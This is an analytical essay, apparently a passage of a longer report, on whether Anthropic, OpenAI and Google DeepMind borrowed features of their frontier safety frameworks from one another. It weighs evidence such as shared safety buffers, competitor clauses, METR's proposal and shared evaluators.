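The first premise is true of the framework as a whole but not of every feature. OpenAI was first with three of the ten features in the table. One of these is automated AI research, though Anthropic had included it in 2023 in an "early guess" at what ASL-4 might involve, three months before OpenAI set a threshold. Anthropic worried that the weights of a model with this capability would be a "massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Google DeepMind gave much the same reason for its threshold in 2024.

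The second premise is well supported. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's RSP, and OpenAI was discussing responsible scaling policies by name five weeks after Anthropic published the first one.

The best evidence for the third premise is in Google DeepMind's rules for testing. In the main text of its first framework, Google DeepMind promises only an "adequate safety buffer", but a footnote gives a size. It wanted tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level. Anthropic had also aimed for a sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind may simply have matched the buffer to its sixfold testing interval, since a warning has to come at least one interval ahead.

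That design would leave little margin, however. In the earlier example of a model that becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and is tested at 99, Google DeepMind's next test would come at 594 units, almost at the threshold, and Anthropic's at 396. A company that worked out its buffer from scratch would probably have wanted more room, so it is somewhat more likely that the number came from Anthropic. The sixfold buffer, the three-month period and the term "safety buffer" should count as one piece of evidence, because a drafter who adopted one of them could easily have adopted the others.

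Microsoft's framework shows that drafters in this field reuse one another's language. In the passages METR quotes, Microsoft grades weapons risks as Low, Medium, High and Critical, and its Medium level concerns help for an "existing expert", as in OpenAI's beta. Its High level mentions people with a "STEM education", much like Anthropic's threshold, and its phrase about the cost of automated research matches Google DeepMind's. Microsoft is not a typical case, because it had unusually close contact with OpenAI through their joint safety board. Still, its apparent borrowing from all three frameworks makes it more plausible that the three borrowed from each other.

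The competitor clause shows why the fourth premise is the weakest. METR's 2023 proposal had already suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer should then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2024 footnote contains milder versions of this advocacy and disclosure, since the company promised to make the case for regulation and to acknowledge the overall risk. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but no advocacy. Anthropic had worked closely with METR and probably started from METR's suggestion, while OpenAI could have used either METR's text or Anthropic's.

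### Anthropic's claim of influence

Anthropic hoped from the start that other developers would imitate its policy. In its September 2023 announcement, it wrote that its system might create a "race to the top" if frontier developers adopted it as a standard. By May 2025, it was describing the RSP as a possible "prototype for other companies". In its February 2026 post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic said that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and that some companies had built classifiers against biological weapons "in a similar vein" to its own.

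Anthropic has an interest in this claim, which it made while explaining why it was giving up its best-known promise. A policy that has changed a whole industry is easier to defend, even if Anthropic no longer follows all of it. In Anthropic's favour, the same post admits failures, including that the company's thresholds mostly did not create the agreement about risks it had hoped for.

"A few months" is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but understates the time for Google DeepMind, which took eight. The order of events also fits other explanations. OpenAI said in October 2023 that lessons from its joint board's review of GPT-4 would inform the design of its framework, so at least part of that design came from inside the company. In November 2023, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, credited the Alignment Research Center, then the home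 of ARC Evals, with first suggesting such policies.

GovAI gives Anthropic some outside support, saying that "many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP". It does not name the companies. Eleven came after Anthropic, so the statement could be true even if neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind modeled its framework on the RSP.

It is also easier to encourage a rival to publish a framework than to get it to copy one. A rival might publish sooner because Anthropic has a framework, then fill its own with its own ideas. OpenAI's explanation of why it had not called its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy is good evidence of this kind of influence, since the company evidently expected readers to compare the two. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible if it means that the RSP put pressure on rivals to publish something similar, but its post offers no evidence that they took particular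 features from the RSP.

### Two versions of the race to the top

Anthropic argued in 2023 that a rule to pause scaling when safeguards are inadequate would make companies compete on safety, because the company that solved the safety problem first could also scale first. This works only if every major competitor has such a rule and obeys it even when that hurts its business. Otherwise, a company that ignores the rule gets ahead. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. This removed much of the incentive to solve the safety problem first, because inadequate safeguards no longer necessarily delay its next model.

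In Amodei's later account, companies adopt their rivals' good practices to compete for staff. This competition can work without binding rules, but it favours practices that job applicants and customers can see, such as a published report, over those that outsiders cannot easily judge, such as the security of a data centre.

### The case for shared templates

All three companies now credit METR by name. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so in their first frameworks. OpenAI did so in May 2026, when it wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that its approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR". This is a clearer statement of influence than anything OpenAI has said about Anthropic's policy. But it came more than two years after the beta, in a document written mainly for regulators, and OpenAI may be more comfortable crediting a nonprofit than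 a competitor.

The voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023 were another early shared source. Anthropic said that its ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with them. In the beta text archived by AGORA, OpenAI called its framework "one more way" of meeting them.

The frameworks' choice of dangers also has a common source. In May 2023, before any of the frameworks existed, Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development, persuasion and self-proliferation among the dangerous capabilities of AI models. All three appear in OpenAI's beta framework, and two appear in Google DeepMind's first framework.

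Templates explain details, such as report names and testing intervals, much less well. A company's own account of which template it followed can also be misleading. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the company's progress on the pledges from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and begins its section on frontier risk with the December 2023 framework. That framework came out five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot have caused it.

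### The case for independent convergence

The three companies build similar models by similar methods, so they tend to run into the same problems. The best example is their tests for biological weapons risk. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

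OpenAI describes the same difficulty. Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Companies with such tests have few sensible options, so the two could have adopted this precaution independently.

Shared evaluators make it harder to tell whether the companies reached similar conclusions independently. ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to replicate and gather resources, and found them ineffective. It also worked with Anthropic on similar tests of a model close to Claude 2. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had comparable evidence about autonomy before either published a framework, and might have drawn similar conclusions separately. But the same people at ARC had designed the tests and explained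 why they mattered, so ARC was also a common source.

Convergence is the most convincing explanation where the companies solved the same problem differently. For example, all three had to decide what to do about abilities they could not yet measure, and they produced lists with different entries and different duties. Convergence is least convincing as an explanation for the report names, which OpenAI and Anthropic shared but Google DeepMind did not.

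### Documented channels of exchange

People are the best-documented link between the early texts. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme risks, was one of the eight people who developed Google DeepMind's first framework. Toby Shevlane, the paper's lead author, is thanked in the framework for his contributions. The paper also had authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Farquhar and Shevlane had worked with people at both rivals.

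People also moved between employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024, between the releases of OpenAI's beta framework and Anthropic's RSP 2.0. He could have brought ideas with him, but his move is not evidence that any particular rule came from OpenAI. Only Holden Karnofsky has a documented role in drafting on both sides of a possible borrowing, having worked on METR's proposal and then on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

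The companies also planned ways to share test results. In its first RSP, Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 measures would include a process for telling other developers about dangerous findings, including threats to national security and signs of autonomous replication. Five weeks later, OpenAI said it had started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum to create a confidential mechanism for such disclosures, covering weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation. Such a channel mainly carries evidence about models, but companies that see the same evidence are more likely to choose similar thresholds.

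The companies could also learn from each other's published policies. In October 2023, leading AI companies published their safety policies at the request of the UK Government, which hoped to encourage "the sharing of best practice within the AI community". OpenAI then had more than seven weeks to read its rivals' policies before it released the beta.

### Three kinds of pressure

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds of pressure that make organizations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and from other organizations a company depends on. Imitative, or "mimetic", pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads a company to copy one that seems more successful or legitimate. Professional, or "normative", pressure comes from people with similar training and contacts, who bring the same ideas to different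 employers. DiMaggio and Powell warned that these pressures are hard to separate in practice, and that organizations can grow alike without becoming more effective.

**Professional pressure** fits the period from early 2023 to May 2024 best. A small group of researchers wrote the joint paper, tested models for more than one company and advised on the first policies. Governments were asking for commitments but had not written detailed rules. There was probably some imitation too, as Google DeepMind's safety buffer suggests.

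**Imitative pressure** becomes more important from October 2024 to April 2025, at least for OpenAI, which cited Anthropic for its reports and Meta for its criteria. Uncertainty was high. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. Other companies could learn from this failure as well as from Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind dropped its own numbers four months later, though it did not mention Anthropic's experience. It also kept its own names and procedures, so imitation explains its choices less well than OpenAI's.

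**Coercive pressure** has been strongest since the summer of 2025. OpenAI says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and the EU code. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework concerned risks from "powerful capabilities", but in September the company switched to "high-impact capabilities", the term that the EU's AI Act uses to identify the models with the greatest risks.

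Legal pressure has not made the voluntary policies uniform, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI deal with most of their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the RSP in 2026 while continuing to publish what the law required. When OpenAI published its new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows that a legal category may do little to change how a company approaches a risk. Its governance framework covers manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand.

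### Higher standards or shared loopholes

The best evidence that borrowing raised standards comes from safeguards against biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3, hoping they would offer "useful insights" to others. The plans included having a small, cheap model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. OpenAI used a similar two-stage system for ChatGPT agent nine months later. This supports Anthropic's claim about classifiers, although any company that wants to screen millions of conversations cheaply might think of the same design.

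OpenAI's switch from repeated capability tests to a separate Safeguards Report is an improvement with a better-documented link to Anthropic.

The competitor clause is the strongest evidence on the other side. Within six months, all three companies published provisions that could let them lower at least some safeguards because of other developers' models. If OpenAI took its clause from Anthropic, it also added the condition that its own safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

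Companies may also have followed one another in narrowing the list of dangers. OpenAI removed binding thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons in April 2025. Ten months later Anthropic dropped the same risks from the RSP, without explanation according to GovAI. Google DeepMind has kept them. Anthropic could have been following OpenAI, but it could equally have decided that a model is little help to an attacker who still needs fissile material.

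Companies can also weaken their policies without an example to follow. OpenAI's beta promised tests on versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that version 2 no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was still glad overall that it had updated the framework.

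The main fear after Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was that rivals would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI has not revised its framework since, and Google DeepMind has done so once, mostly making it stricter. Seven weeks after the rewrite, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse and added lower thresholds, as the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes. It may have planned these changes before it saw Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI has promised a revision, which will show whether it also makes its framework stricter.

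Imitation between companies probably spreads features that are easy to adopt faster than those that take more work, whether or not they make models safer. A company can adopt a rival's report title or exception with almost no effort, whereas Anthropic expected the security for ASL-3 to occupy 5–10% of its staff. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards has the same bias, since it applies only when the cost is similar or lower.
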